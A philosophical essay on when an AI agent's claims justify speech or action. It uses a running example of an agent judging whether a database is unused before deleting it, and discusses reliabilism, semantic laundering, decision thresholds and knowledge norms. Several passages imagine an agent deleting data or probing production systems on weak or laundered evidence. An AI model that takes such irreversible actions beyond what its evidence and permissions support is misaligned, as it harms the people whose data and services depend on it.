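A change of place can affect reliability as much as a change of subgroup. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. By his account, it did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The disagreement with local doctors shows that a hospital in Denmark couldn't rely on the American record alone, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

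According to *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025), Humphreys has a different objection to counting successes, which is that some misrepresentations are so egregious that they count against an algorithm's reliability however rarely they occur. An agent that once reported the company's busiest database as unused would worry an engineer more than one that missed a yearly job, although each made one mistake. Durán responds by adding conditions meant to prevent such errors, which concedes that a simple success rate leaves out something a user should know.

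### Asking for more than a track record

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose a broader test. They say that a trustworthy agent must be competent, make claims that others can test and refute, and behave as an honest inquirer would. They agree with reliabilists that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

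Competence in their sense includes distinguishing established facts from inferences and speculation, and keeping up as facts change. For example, an agent that learns there is a new pope should also update any of its claims about the Catholic Church's views that depended on who was pope. The agent's undated note could easily fail such a test.

Their demand for refutable claims helps with the reference class problem. They want an agent to provide an audit trail on request and to state the conditions under which its conclusion would fail. The storage agent could add, "This conclusion fails if any job runs less than once every 90 days." An engineer who reads that knows which group of databases to worry about, even if nobody has measured the agent's success rate on that group.

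Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. They also cite research suggesting that people may ignore a complex explanation, or trust the system too much just because it gave one. The condition in the agent's report is useful mainly because the engineer can check it against the job scheduler without believing anything about how the agent reasoned. For high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide how much error is unacceptable in autonomous systems.

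### Kim's three routes to acceptance

When the next user is another step of the agent, nobody may be there to ask about reference classes. The surrounding software then has to decide what the model may use as a premise. Kim (2026), in *Epistemic Architecture of Accountable Artificial Agents*, describes three routes by which an agent can justifiably accept an input, based on a design called the Structured Cognitive Loop:

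- Tool observation: a tool has actually returned the information, as when a log search returns no requests.
- Human judgment: a person with the standing to decide has supplied it, as when the database's owner says what the database is for.
- Retrieved evidence: the software has searched a collection of documents and admitted only those that pass a threshold.

Kim's Grounding Principle requires the system to fix the basis for its reasoning at the start of each turn. This is meant to prevent circular drift, in which a model treats its own earlier statements as evidence. Under a strict version, the agent could not write "No service uses this database" and then cite that sentence as a reason to delete the database.

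Kim holds that an accountable agent can take in an input if and only if the agent's designers can specify three conditions for that input, called horizon, warrant and commitment. These seem to correspond to the record Kim says society needs from such agents, which shows what the system considered, under what conditions it admitted each input, and where responsibility lies. For the log search, the horizon might be the databases and dates it covered, and the warrant might be a rule that only complete logs count. The commitment would be the point at which the system adopts the result as a premise and someone becomes answerable for it.

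This is one author's proposal, and it bases a general condition on a single design. It is a useful checklist because it requires designers to write down why the system may rely on each input. But the conditions they specify may still be inadequate. For example, if the threshold for documents measures relevance, an outdated wiki page entitled "Databases nobody uses" could easily pass. Someone still has to test how often each route admits false claims, and in which classes of cases.

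### Semantic laundering

The tool route works only if the tool returns an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common agent software doesn't check this. On their definition, a step strengthens the support for a claim only if it adds a new observation or a new rule of inference that someone has independently shown to be correct. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as well supported without any such step.

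Their trace of the error involves an "expert" tool that assesses risk. In the database case, it could go like this:

1. The agent's model guesses from the name "old_test" that nothing uses the database.
2. It writes a tool call to a program named "usage_expert".
3. The program sends the question to another language model, which has no access to the logs.
4. That model answers, "No service uses this database."
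5. The surrounding software records the answer as a tool result, just as it would record the result of a log search.
6. The agent's model takes the answer as a finding and recommends deletion.

By the end, a guess from a name has the same standing as a search, even though nobody has looked at a log. Romanchuk and Bondar give a medical example in which a model suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The software records the suggestion as an observation, and the system may then state the diagnosis without qualification.

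They also argue, in what they call a theorem, that circular justification is inevitable if a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets generated claims influence which claims it may assert. They add that a better model in step 4 won't remove the circularity. They present this as a result about system design, did not set out to test it by experiment, and say it holds only under those assumptions.

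A defender of acceptance rules can reply that the assumptions are optional, and Romanchuk and Bondar agree. Their remedy is to label each tool by whether it observes the world, computes something from observations, or generates text, and to stop generated text from counting as an observation. Kim's requirement that a stored fact come from a tool observation could work the same way, if the software can tell which tools observe the world.

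A reliabilist can go further and say that a generated answer may be good evidence even though it isn't an observation. Suppose the company had tested "usage_expert" on hundreds of similar databases and found it right 98 per cent of the time. Its answer would then give the engineer reason to believe that the database was unused, much as a consultant's opinion might. Asking it wouldn't be circular either, if its mistakes were largely independent of the first model's. Romanchuk and Bondar resist this, because they hold that a claim's standing doesn't depend on the quality of whatever generated it, and they don't count generation by a model as a validated rule. But the test results are observations, and they bear on whether the answer is true. The reliabilist seems right, though only for a tool tested on the relevant class of cases. The software should then record the answer as text generated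 by a tool with a known success rate, not as an observation.

Labelling each tool won't catch every case. Romanchuk and Bondar class database queries as observations, but an agent may keep its memory in a database. When next month's run retrieves the note "No service uses this database" from that memory, the query is an observation that the note exists, not that it is true. The label therefore has to stay attached to the stored claim, whichever tool later retrieves it.

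Kim's human route can go wrong in the same way. If an engineer approves the agent's claim after reading only the agent's summary, the system may record the claim as her judgment even though she added no evidence. Her approval would count as a separate ground only if she brought evidence that the agent didn't give her, such as what she found in the job scheduler.

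## The view that the evidence required depends on the cost of error

An engineer who reads the logs herself, instead of the agent's summary of them, might end up 95 per cent confident that no service uses the database. That is probably enough for her to say so in a report, but not enough to delete the database if the company has no other copy of the data. Many statisticians and philosophers conclude from cases like this that how much evidence an act needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Some philosophers also think the stakes affect whether she knows that no service uses the database, but she can decide whether to delete it without settling that question, using only the probability of a mistake and the harm it would do.

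### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is right. Suppose that acting on it gains 1 if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, and that doing nothing gains and loses nothing. The expected value of acting, which is the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities, is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Acting pays when this is at least zero. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *L*) ≥ *L*, and so

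*p* ≥ *L* / (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting is worthwhile. Because the gain from a success is always 1, *L* is the ratio of the loss from a mistake to that gain.

Here are some invented figures for the database case, with *p* at 0.95 throughout:

| Option | Loss if wrong | Threshold | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that no service uses the database | 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
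| Delete it with no backup | 99 | 0.99 | −4.00 |
| Delete it but keep a backup | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check first, and delete only if it is unused | – | – | 0.85 |

A false report wastes some planning, a loss of 4 in the table, so the value of reporting is 0.95 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.75. Wrongly deleting the only copy of data that a service needs is a loss of 99, so the value of deleting is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99, or −4. The same evidence therefore justifies the report but not the deletion. With a backup, a wrong deletion causes only an outage while somebody restores the data, so the loss falls to 9. The engineer can now delete the database, even though she has learned nothing new about it, because the mistake is easier to undo.

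The last row assumes that opening the company's job scheduler would settle the question and reduce the payoff by 0.10. In 95 cases out of 100, the agent confirms that the database is unused, deletes it and gains 1. In the other five, the agent finds a use and leaves the database alone. The expected payoff is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which is higher than the payoff from relying on the backup.

A fairly reliable check may not be enough. If it detects only four out of five cases in which the database is in use, the agent would still delete a database in use one time in 100, and the value would be 0.95 − 0.01 × 99 − 0.10, or −0.14. After a clean result, the probability that the database is unused would be 0.95/0.96, or about 0.9896, just short of the 0.99 required for deletion.

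### Neyman and Rudner: accepting as a decision

Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern hypothesis testing, held that a statistician who accepts a hypothesis decides to act in a certain way and need not believe that it is true. He judged a testing rule by how often it would reject a true hypothesis and how often it would accept a false one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, quotes a 1950 textbook in which Neyman calls it "a subjective matter" which error is more important to avoid.

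Neyman's error rates differ from the *p* in the formula. A rule might clear every unused database for deletion but also, by mistake, 5 per cent of those in use. If 500 of a company's 1,000 databases are in use, the rule clears 25 of them along with the 500 unused ones, so about 95 per cent of the cleared databases are unused. If 900 are in use, it clears 45 of them along with the 100 unused ones, so only about 69 per cent of the cleared databases are unused. Rudner overlooks this difference in a footnote, where he takes testing at the 5 per cent level to mean being wrong once in every twenty uses.

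His main argument doesn't depend on that footnote. Rudner says that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science, and not only when they choose a topic or let prejudice influence them.

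He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves that question. He worried that scientists who don't notice they are making these judgments will make them haphazardly.

The same worry applies to an AI system that prints "No service uses this database" without qualification. Its developers may never have discussed a threshold, but the system still stops hedging at some level of confidence. If that level is 0.95, it matches the formula's threshold when a mistake is 19 times as bad as a success is good, because 19/20 is 0.95. That ratio might suit a storage report, but the system would give the same unqualified answer to a reader for whom the ratio was 99 to 1.

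Jülich's chatbot could call a corruption charge warranted once its support score reached 0.7. If that score were a probability, the threshold would suit a case where a false accusation did about 2.3 times as much harm as a true one did good, but most ministers would put the harm higher.

### Jeffrey: give the probability and leave the decision

Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid the value judgment by reporting only the probability of a hypothesis and letting other people decide whether to accept it. A scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and accepting that hypothesis also requires a value judgment.

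Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defends the proposal anyway. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. The hypothesis that the batch contains no active virus doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. The evidence might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. Accepting the hypothesis for every use would therefore be too lenient for the doctor, and rejecting it would be too strict for the vet. Likewise, the strictest standard that anyone might need would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give the vet and the doctor the same probability, or else make a separate decision for each use.

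He acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives hypotheses their probabilities, and that it doesn't much resemble science in practice, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving them a probability. He answered Rudner's objection by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, but he counted the objection among the most serious problems for his view.

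For an AI system that only gives advice, Jeffrey's division of labour works well. If the agent reports a probability of 0.95, a manager can put the claim in a report, and an engineer can see that she needs more evidence before deleting anything. But the agent must be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers at that confidence that prove right. Suppose that only 80 per cent of the databases to which the agent gives 0.95 are really unused. Deleting one with a backup then has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1, instead of the 0.50 implied by the agent's stated probability.

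Some of Rudner's objection still holds in practice. An agent has to stop looking for evidence before it can report 0.95, and if it stops after 90 days of logs, it treats 90 days as enough for the purpose. The form of the report matters too. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they have to communicate their results. If the company's dashboard can show only "in use" or "unused", somebody has to decide how the agent should round 0.95, and that decision depends on which mistake would be worse.

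Jeffrey's proposal also assumes that somebody else makes the decision. When the agent itself sends the deletion command, no engineer considers the probability before the deletion, so the company also has to give the agent or its surrounding software an estimate of how bad each possible error would be.

### Levi: accepting a claim without acting on it

Isaac Levi's *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984, first published in 1960) argues that scientists can accept hypotheses and still be value-neutral. Levi thought Rudner had conceded too much by giving scientists' values a part in acceptance, and Jeffrey by denying that scientists accept hypotheses at all.

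According to Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, Levi's main point against Rudner is that a person can accept a hypothesis without having any practical aim, so accepting it is not the same as choosing to act on it. Levi agreed that scientists need some minimum probability for acceptance but denied that this minimum has to reflect the investigator's own preferences. In his view, scientists may make a value judgment when they commit themselves to the rules of inference, but they need not make any more after that.

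In Audi's version of Rudner's drug example, a scientist can accept that a drug is not toxic but still plan more tests and refuse to support its general use. She has answered one question about the hypothesis and another about what it is reasonable to do, given how probable the hypothesis is. Her acceptance might still affect what she does. For example, she might take the drug herself if her life depended on it.

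This seems to defeat Rudner's claim that acceptance must involve moral judgment, but it leaves unclear where a purely scientific minimum probability would come from and why it should be 0.95 rather than 0.99. Levi's 1960 paper did not settle whether the rules of inference would give every investigator the same minimum.

Any fixed minimum probability below certainty also leads to the lottery paradox, which Audi describes. If we accept every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.999, then in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets we must accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, although we know that one will win.

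A version of the paradox arises in the database case. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 databases and correctly gives each a probability of 0.999 of being unused. If the cases are independent, the probability that all of them are unused is only about 0.37, so the agent shouldn't report that none is in use. Yet each deletion, even without a backup, has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.001 × 99, or 0.90. On these figures, the company could reasonably let the agent delete all 1,000 while believing that at least one deletion would probably be a mistake, because acting on each claim doesn't require accepting that all of them are true.

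On Levi's view, an agent could record "No service uses this database" as an accepted finding while the deletion software applied its own stricter threshold. The record must then include the probability and the evidence. Otherwise, the software can't distinguish a finding that barely passed at 0.95 from one that would also justify the deletion.

### Stating the penalty in advance

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same arithmetic to the tests that developers use to compare language models. They argue that models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula, *L* and the threshold are both 0, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular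 tests they examined used this kind of grading.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence target *t* and that the model answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which seems to be a mistake), and 9 for 0.9.

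In the database case, the report corresponds to a target of 0.80 and the deletion without a backup to a target of 0.99. A model that is 95 per cent sure should therefore answer when the penalty is 4 and say "I don't know" when the penalty is 99. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". A grader can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model to state a probability. Experiments are needed to show whether models adjust their answers in this way.

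Kalai and colleagues think the penalty should ideally match the harm an error does in real life, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They accept targets that are somewhat arbitrary or even random, provided that the instructions state them. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model responds to the penalty at all, but a company that lets an agent delete things can't choose its penalty at random. Kalai and colleagues also accept that their scheme doesn't distinguish between large and small errors.

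### When several things must be right

An act usually depends on more than one claim. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) discusses voice assistants that carry out spoken commands. An assistant should carry out a command only if the speaker was addressing it and was entitled to give the command, and if it recognised the words correctly. If the assistant assigns each of these three conditions a probability of 0.95, and they are independent given the audio, the probability that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 0.86. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95.

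The alternative to acting here is asking the user, not doing nothing. A right action scores 1 and a wrong one scores −*C*. Asking scores 0.7, because it leads to the right action but takes up some of the user's time, which is valued at 0.3. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, acting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and the assistant should act without asking only if that is at least 0.7. This requires a *p* of at least 0.85 for an action that is easy to reverse, with *C* at 1, and about 0.97 for one that can't be reversed, with *C* at 10. A probability of 0.86 is therefore just enough to read out the weather but not to place an order.

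If the only alternative were to do nothing, the thresholds would be 0.50 and 0.91. Being able to ask a question that burdens the user little therefore raises the confidence an assistant needs before it acts on its own. If questions often fail because users mishear them or walk away, the thresholds fall. If one question in five fails and the silence itself does no harm, they are 0.75 and 0.95.

The job scheduler has the same effect in the database case. Skipping the check saves the agent 0.10 but adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 99. Skipping it therefore makes sense only if *p* is at least about 0.999, whereas 0.99 would be enough if no check were available.

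An agent can also easily overrate its evidence if it doesn't multiply the probabilities involved. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that it has the right database, 95 per cent sure that the logs are complete, and 95 per cent sure that every job runs at least once every 90 days. If these are independent, the probability that all three hold is again about 0.86. Even with a backup, deletion is then worth −0.43, not 0.50. The 0.95 in the table has to account for everything that could make the deletion this kind of mistake.

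Latif and colleagues tested a separate decision layer, which could act, wait, ask or stay silent, on recordings of speech. With this layer, the system carried out between 7 and 10 per cent of remarks meant for someone else as commands, down from 41 per cent. It still served 83 to 85 per cent of valid requests, assuming its clarifying questions succeeded. Latif and colleagues treat a match with an enrolled voice as a stand-in for permission, a considerable simplification, since recognising a speaker doesn't establish that she may give a particular command.

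### Acting to find out

Opening the job scheduler changes nothing in the databases. Cognitive scientists call this an epistemic action, one taken to inform a later choice. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Before Agents Decide* that designers should give AI agents the means to take such actions and the judgment to know when they need them. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube turns the whole cube over to see its hidden faces, which brings the puzzle no closer to a solution but makes the next move easier to choose. An agent that can see only one face can't work out the colours on the others, however well it reasons.

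They describe three kinds of epistemic action, all of which have a use in the storage review:

- Acquiring evidence: the agent opens the job scheduler or asks the database's owner.
- Transforming evidence: it sorts the log entries by month and by service, so that a gap in the records stands out.
- Probing: it blocks connections to the database for an hour and sees whether anything fails.

Liu and colleagues use a standard rule for choosing among such actions. For each one, the agent estimates how good its later decision would be with the new evidence, subtracts the loss from gathering that evidence, and compares the result with the value of deciding now. Without a backup, the best decision now is to leave the database alone, which is worth 0, so a conclusive check is worth making if the loss from it is at most 0.95. With a backup, deleting now is already worth 0.50, so the limit falls to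 0.45.

The rule can rank only the actions the agent can take. An agent without access to the scheduler can't choose to open it, even if it estimates the value of every other action perfectly. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the tools that designers provide as more important than the rule. They report that none of the systems they discuss yet chooses among all three kinds of action and justifies both acting and stopping.

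Gathering evidence can itself do harm. Blocking a database for an hour to see whether anything still uses it might stop a payment from going through, and an hour without problems would be almost no evidence about whether a year-end accounting job needs it. So an AI should estimate the harm such a test could do before running it, and sometimes it also needs permission.

### When nobody knows the numbers

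Real companies seldom know that a mistake would cost 99 or that a claim has a probability of 0.95. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that models' stated confidences are often inaccurate and that people may only be able to describe a cost as "hard to undo". People could mistake a precise threshold calculated from invented numbers for a measurement.

Often, though, the engineer needs to know only which side of the threshold the probability is on. If she knows only that it lies between 0.92 and 0.97, she may still publish the report and delete with a backup, but she must not delete without one. A range from 0.85 to 0.97 would leave the deletion with a backup undecided, which would be a good reason to open the scheduler. She doesn't need an exact figure for the harm of a mistake either. At a probability of 0.95, she only has to judge whether a mistake would be more than 19 times as bad as a success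 would be good. She should be able to judge that quickly for the only copy of a customer's records.

Sometimes she can't give even a rough probability. Jeffrey discusses minimax, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for such cases. Under this rule, she chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. If the missed gain from keeping an unused database counts as a loss of 1, then keeping the database risks a loss of at most 1, deleting it without a backup risks a loss of 99, and a conclusive check brings a loss of 0.10 whatever it finds. She would therefore choose the check, which seems sensible.

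If no check is available, minimax favours keeping the database however unlikely it is that anything uses it. Jeffrey objects that anyone who always followed this rule would be assuming that the world is arranged to thwart them. He accepts that extreme caution is sometimes right, but says we lack an account of when. Inaction can also cause harm. If the old database had a security flaw, so that leaving it running meant a loss of 9, the threshold for deleting it without a backup would fall from 0.99 to 0.90.

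### Wrongs without a price

A different objection is that some wrongs don't belong in the calculation at all. Because *L* is the loss divided by the gain, a larger gain lowers the threshold. If the company stood to save a hundred times as much by deleting the database, *L* would fall from 99 to 0.99 and the threshold to about 0.50. The agent could then delete the only copy of the company's customers' records with about a 50% chance of being right, even though the customers would bear much of the loss and the company would keep the saving.

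Giving the loss more weight does not solve the problem, because a large enough saving will still outweigh it. Liu and colleagues suggest that privacy and safety may be constraints instead of costs. A constraint removes an option before anyone compares values. If the law requires the company to keep the records, the agent should not consider deleting them, whatever the saving.

An agent bound by constraints still has to consider probabilities, because it may be unsure whether a constraint applies. It can rarely be certain, for example, that no law protects a database. If the slightest chance of breaking the law ruled out a deletion, the agent could delete almost nothing. The company therefore has to decide how sure the agent must be that a deletion is lawful, but it can set that threshold in advance and not lower it for larger savings.

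## The view that one standard governs both saying and doing

If an engineer deletes a database that a service still needs, her manager may well tell her, "You didn't know it was unused," even though the calculation of expected value does not refer to knowledge. He could make the same complaint about a careless sentence in a report. Some philosophers conclude that one standard governs saying and doing. Some of them hold that this standard is knowledge, while others treat assertion as an act that must meet the same standards as any other.

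A stronger version of the database case shows how they differ. Suppose the logs are complete, the job scheduler lists nothing, and the probability that no service uses the database is 0.995. Suppose also that no service does in fact use it. There is no backup, but calling the database's owner would settle the question and, like the check in the earlier figures, reduce the payoff by 0.10. Philosophers dispute whether an AI agent can know anything, so suppose an engineer with the same evidence makes the decision instead. By everyday standards, she probably knows that no service uses the database.

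### Knowledge as the norm of action

In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley oppose the standard picture, in which rational action depends on how confident people are and how much they value each outcome, not on what they know. They point out that everyday judgments tie knowledge closely to action, and that the standard theories don't explain this. For example, it seems foolish to throw away a lottery ticket before the draw on the ground that it will lose, and the natural criticism is that nobody knows it will. We also blame a father who knew that his son was missing school and did nothing.

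Their principle covers choices in which the best option depends on whether a claim *p* is true. In such a choice, it is appropriate to treat *p* as a reason for acting if and only if one knows that *p*. The engineer faces such a choice, because she should delete the database if it is unused and keep it if it isn't. Under the principle, she may therefore rely on "No service uses this database" if and only if she knows it.

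The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that people often have to act without knowing which option will turn out best. All they can reasonably do is weigh the evidence and choose something with a good chance of success and few drawbacks, and he wouldn't blame them if it then failed. Hawthorne and Stanley can answer that in many such cases people act on probabilities they know. Someone who doesn't know that it will rain may know that rain is 60 per cent likely, and can treat that probability as her reason for taking an umbrella. But taking the umbrella seems sensible even if she has no idea how likely rain is. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, also argues that people may treat something as a reason for acting without knowing it.

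The answer from probabilities also has a drawback. If the engineer may act on the known probability of 0.995, the expected-value calculation determines what she should do, and knowledge matters only as a standard for the numbers she puts into it.

### The surgeon who checks the notes

Jessica Brown's best-known counterexample challenges the other half of the principle, that knowing something is enough to act on it. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. In the afternoon, with the patient anaesthetised, she stops to read the notes. A puzzled student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased. The nurse replies that of course the surgeon knows, but she shouldn't operate without checking, because removing the wrong kidney would be a disaster.

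The engineer is in the same position. If she treats the claim as settled, deleting the database now is worth 1 and calling the owner first is worth 0.90, so the call looks like a waste of time. If she allows for the remaining doubt, deleting now is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 99, or 0.50, and calling first is worth 0.895. She should therefore call, even though she knows what the owner will say.

One way to save the principle is to deny that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that knowledge is actionable. As *Do Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know?* (2014) explains, they think knowledge requires justification, and a justified belief warrants acting in the ways it suggests. So if the surgeon isn't warranted in operating straight away, she doesn't know. A student with the same evidence, who only has to fill in a worksheet, may know. Whether someone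 knows can therefore depend on what is at stake for her.

Keith DeRose's bank cases make this easier to accept. A man who saw his bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago says he knows it will be open tomorrow. But if a large cheque will bounce unless he deposits money before Monday, it seems natural for him to admit, on the same evidence, that he doesn't know and should go in and ask. DeRose concluded that what "know" means depends on the speaker's context. According to *Critical Study of John Hawthorne, Knowledge and Lotteries*, Hawthorne and Stanley hold instead that whether someone knows something depends on that person's own situation.

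This has odd results in the database case. While there is no backup, the engineer doesn't know that the database is unused. Once a colleague makes a backup, the engineer does know, although neither of them has learned anything about who uses it. A defender can say that knowing something means being entitled to stop checking, and that a backup does make it reasonable to stop sooner. The consequence for speech is harder to defend. If one should assert only what one knows, the engineer can't write "No service uses this database" in a routine storage report while she is deciding about the deletion, but a colleague with the same evidence and no deletion to decide about could.

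Williamson replies that the surgeon may know which kidney it is but be so close to the borderline that she doesn't know that she knows. When a lot is at stake, he thinks, people may be to blame for acting unless they also know that they know. Brown has a counterexample to this too, in which a reliable expert identifies a seaweed and the listener's evidence is well above what knowledge ordinarily requires. If the seaweed could overrun the coast and stopping it would mean closing the resorts, the listener should still ask a second expert. Williamson can require people to know that they know that they know, but that seems contrived. If the last person to leave an office knows that she has locked the door, nobody blames her for lacking this third level of knowledge, even if a burglary would ruin the firm.

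A more modest defence rests on the purpose of the check. A surgeon who knows which kidney to remove can't be wrong, because nobody can know something false. But some surgeons who feel just as sure are wrong, and a surgeon can't always tell which group she is in. A hospital therefore has good reason to make them all read the notes. This explains why the surgeon should check, but it gives up much of the principle's appeal, since knowing is no longer enough to act on.

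### What assertion and reasoning are for

Another response keeps knowledge as the standard for speech and thought but not for action. Mona Simion, whom Greenberg answers in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, argues that assertion has a distinctively epistemic function, meaning one that concerns knowledge.

On a functional account, standards come from what a thing is for. Hearts exist today because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, so a heart that doesn't pump is a bad one. Similarly, people keep telling one another things partly because hearers gain knowledge that way. A hearer can normally gain knowledge from a speaker only if the speaker has it, so a good assertion expresses knowledge. The same standard applies to reasoning, including reasoning about what to do, because reasoning normally produces knowledge only when the reasoner knows the premises.

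Most acts, such as eating breakfast or deleting a database, don't have the function of producing knowledge. Prudence and morality still determine how much evidence such an act needs, but that doesn't make their demands standards of knowledge. Similarly, a rule about how loudly to speak might be a rule of etiquette in a library and a safety rule on a building site.

The engineer may therefore write that no service uses the database, and use the claim as a premise, but to be prudent, she must call the owner before she deletes anything. This seems right, but it raises a puzzle. If she may reason from what she knows, she could apparently infer "I should delete it now" from "No service uses this database", and that conclusion is false. The best reply is probably that the argument also needs the premise that an unused database should be deleted immediately, which she doesn't know to be true.

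### Asserting as one more act

Greenberg starts from action and argues that we don't need a special norm of assertion at all. His argument has four steps:

1. A sincere assertion is something a person does for reasons. If a tourist asks you the way to the station and you say it is round the corner, you do so because you want to help and believe that it is round the corner.
2. So in asserting something sincerely, at least where it makes sense to ask about your evidence, you act on your belief in it.
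3. Nobody should act on an epistemically faulty belief.
4. An assertion that rests on such a belief is therefore wrong for the same reason that any other act based on it would be.

He illustrates the third step with Theresa May's decision to call an early British election in 2017, in which her party lost its majority. A critic could challenge her goal by arguing that she didn't need a larger majority, or challenge the belief behind her decision by arguing that she lacked good evidence that she would win one. The objection about evidence is still an objection to what she did. Similarly, holding an unreasonable belief is not a legal offence, but a person who acts on one may be negligent.

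Greenberg deliberately leaves open what makes a belief faulty. The fault might be that the belief is false, lacks justification or falls short of knowledge. Each of the rival norms of assertion has a counterpart for action, so he thinks philosophers can carry on the same debate without assuming that assertion has a norm of its own. He sets lies aside. If someone lies to Nazis about the people hidden under her floorboards, it would be absurd to object that she didn't know that what she said was true. He thinks that if anything is wrong with a lie, it is the deception.

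Brown objects that speech and action can require different amounts of evidence. Sally has read the timetable and believes that the next train is an express. She would prefer an express but can manage without one, so she has enough evidence to board. If a stranger tells her that he absolutely must catch an express, she doesn't seem to have enough evidence to assure him that it is. Greenberg replies that boarding the train and telling the stranger about it are two acts, and that more depends on telling him. If Sally needed an express and the stranger didn't, she could tell him it was one but shouldn't board without checking.

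His reply implies that, in the database case, the sentence, the memory note and the deletion are acts that rely on the same claim, but the evidence each needs depends on its own consequences. The deletion does not always need the most evidence. Wrongly telling a regulator that no service uses the database could do more harm than deleting a copy that somebody can restore within minutes.

### A harmless statement with nothing behind it

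Greenberg's argument is less convincing when nothing depends on the assertion. Suppose a man has a hunch that a jar holds an even number of grains of rice, and sincerely tells a friend, "There's an even number in there." The friend will never act on this, but she might still say, "You can't know that," and her objection would seem reasonable.

Greenberg has difficulty explaining what her point is. He treats the norm against acting on faulty beliefs as part of how we judge acts morally and prudentially, and in his reply about Sally he makes the standard depend on the stakes, so hardly any evidence should be needed when nothing is at stake. He also can't simply blame the man's belief, because he rejects Bernard Williams's theory for doing that, on the grounds that a fault in a belief doesn't show what is wrong with asserting it. He could say that people who make unfounded statements gradually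 become less worth listening to. That is a good reason to avoid the habit, but a weak objection to one remark about rice.

The functional account explains the case more easily, because the friend can't learn the number of grains from a hunch, whatever the stakes. One could also deny that the man did anything wrong, since friends often share hunches. Either way, the difficulty matters less for the storage agent, because a reader or a later step will nearly always rely on what it writes.

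A system without beliefs is a bigger problem for the argument, because such a system's assertions don't rest on a belief that could be faulty. The account already has trouble with Lackey's teacher Stella, who teaches evolution without believing in it. Greenberg suggests that her statement is proper because of her duties as a teacher rather than her evidence. For an agent, we could speak of the premises it relies on instead of its beliefs. The norm would then forbid acting on a poorly supported premise and would cover the agent's note and tool calls as well as its sentences.

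Schiller (2025), in *Directing Thought*, brings speech even closer to action. He starts from Bertrand Russell's remark that ordinary statements carry an implicit "know that", and argues that assertions are a kind of directive, a speech act meant to change what someone does. On his view, a speaker who asserts something tries to get the hearer to accept it, in Cohen's sense or something close to it, and so to act as though it were true. Schiller's theory depends on speakers' intentions, so it applies to the agent's memory note only by analogy. The analogy is good, though, because "No service uses this database" works in the next run much like an instruction to treat the database as unused.

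### Saying more than one would act on

Mandelkern and Dorst apply different standards to speech and action, because they think people can properly assert things on very weak evidence. Besides their game-show contestant, they imagine a lottery with 2,000 tickets, of which Claire holds 500 and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Asked who will win, Jill answers, "It'll be Claire." Claire has only a one in four chance of winning, but Jill's answer seems fine.

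Their explanation is that a speaker balances accuracy against informativeness. A speaker who says "Claire will win" risks being wrong in order to give the listener much more information than "Somebody will win", which is certain to be true but uninformative. How much risk a speaker should take depends on the conversation, and a witness under oath should take much less than Jill.

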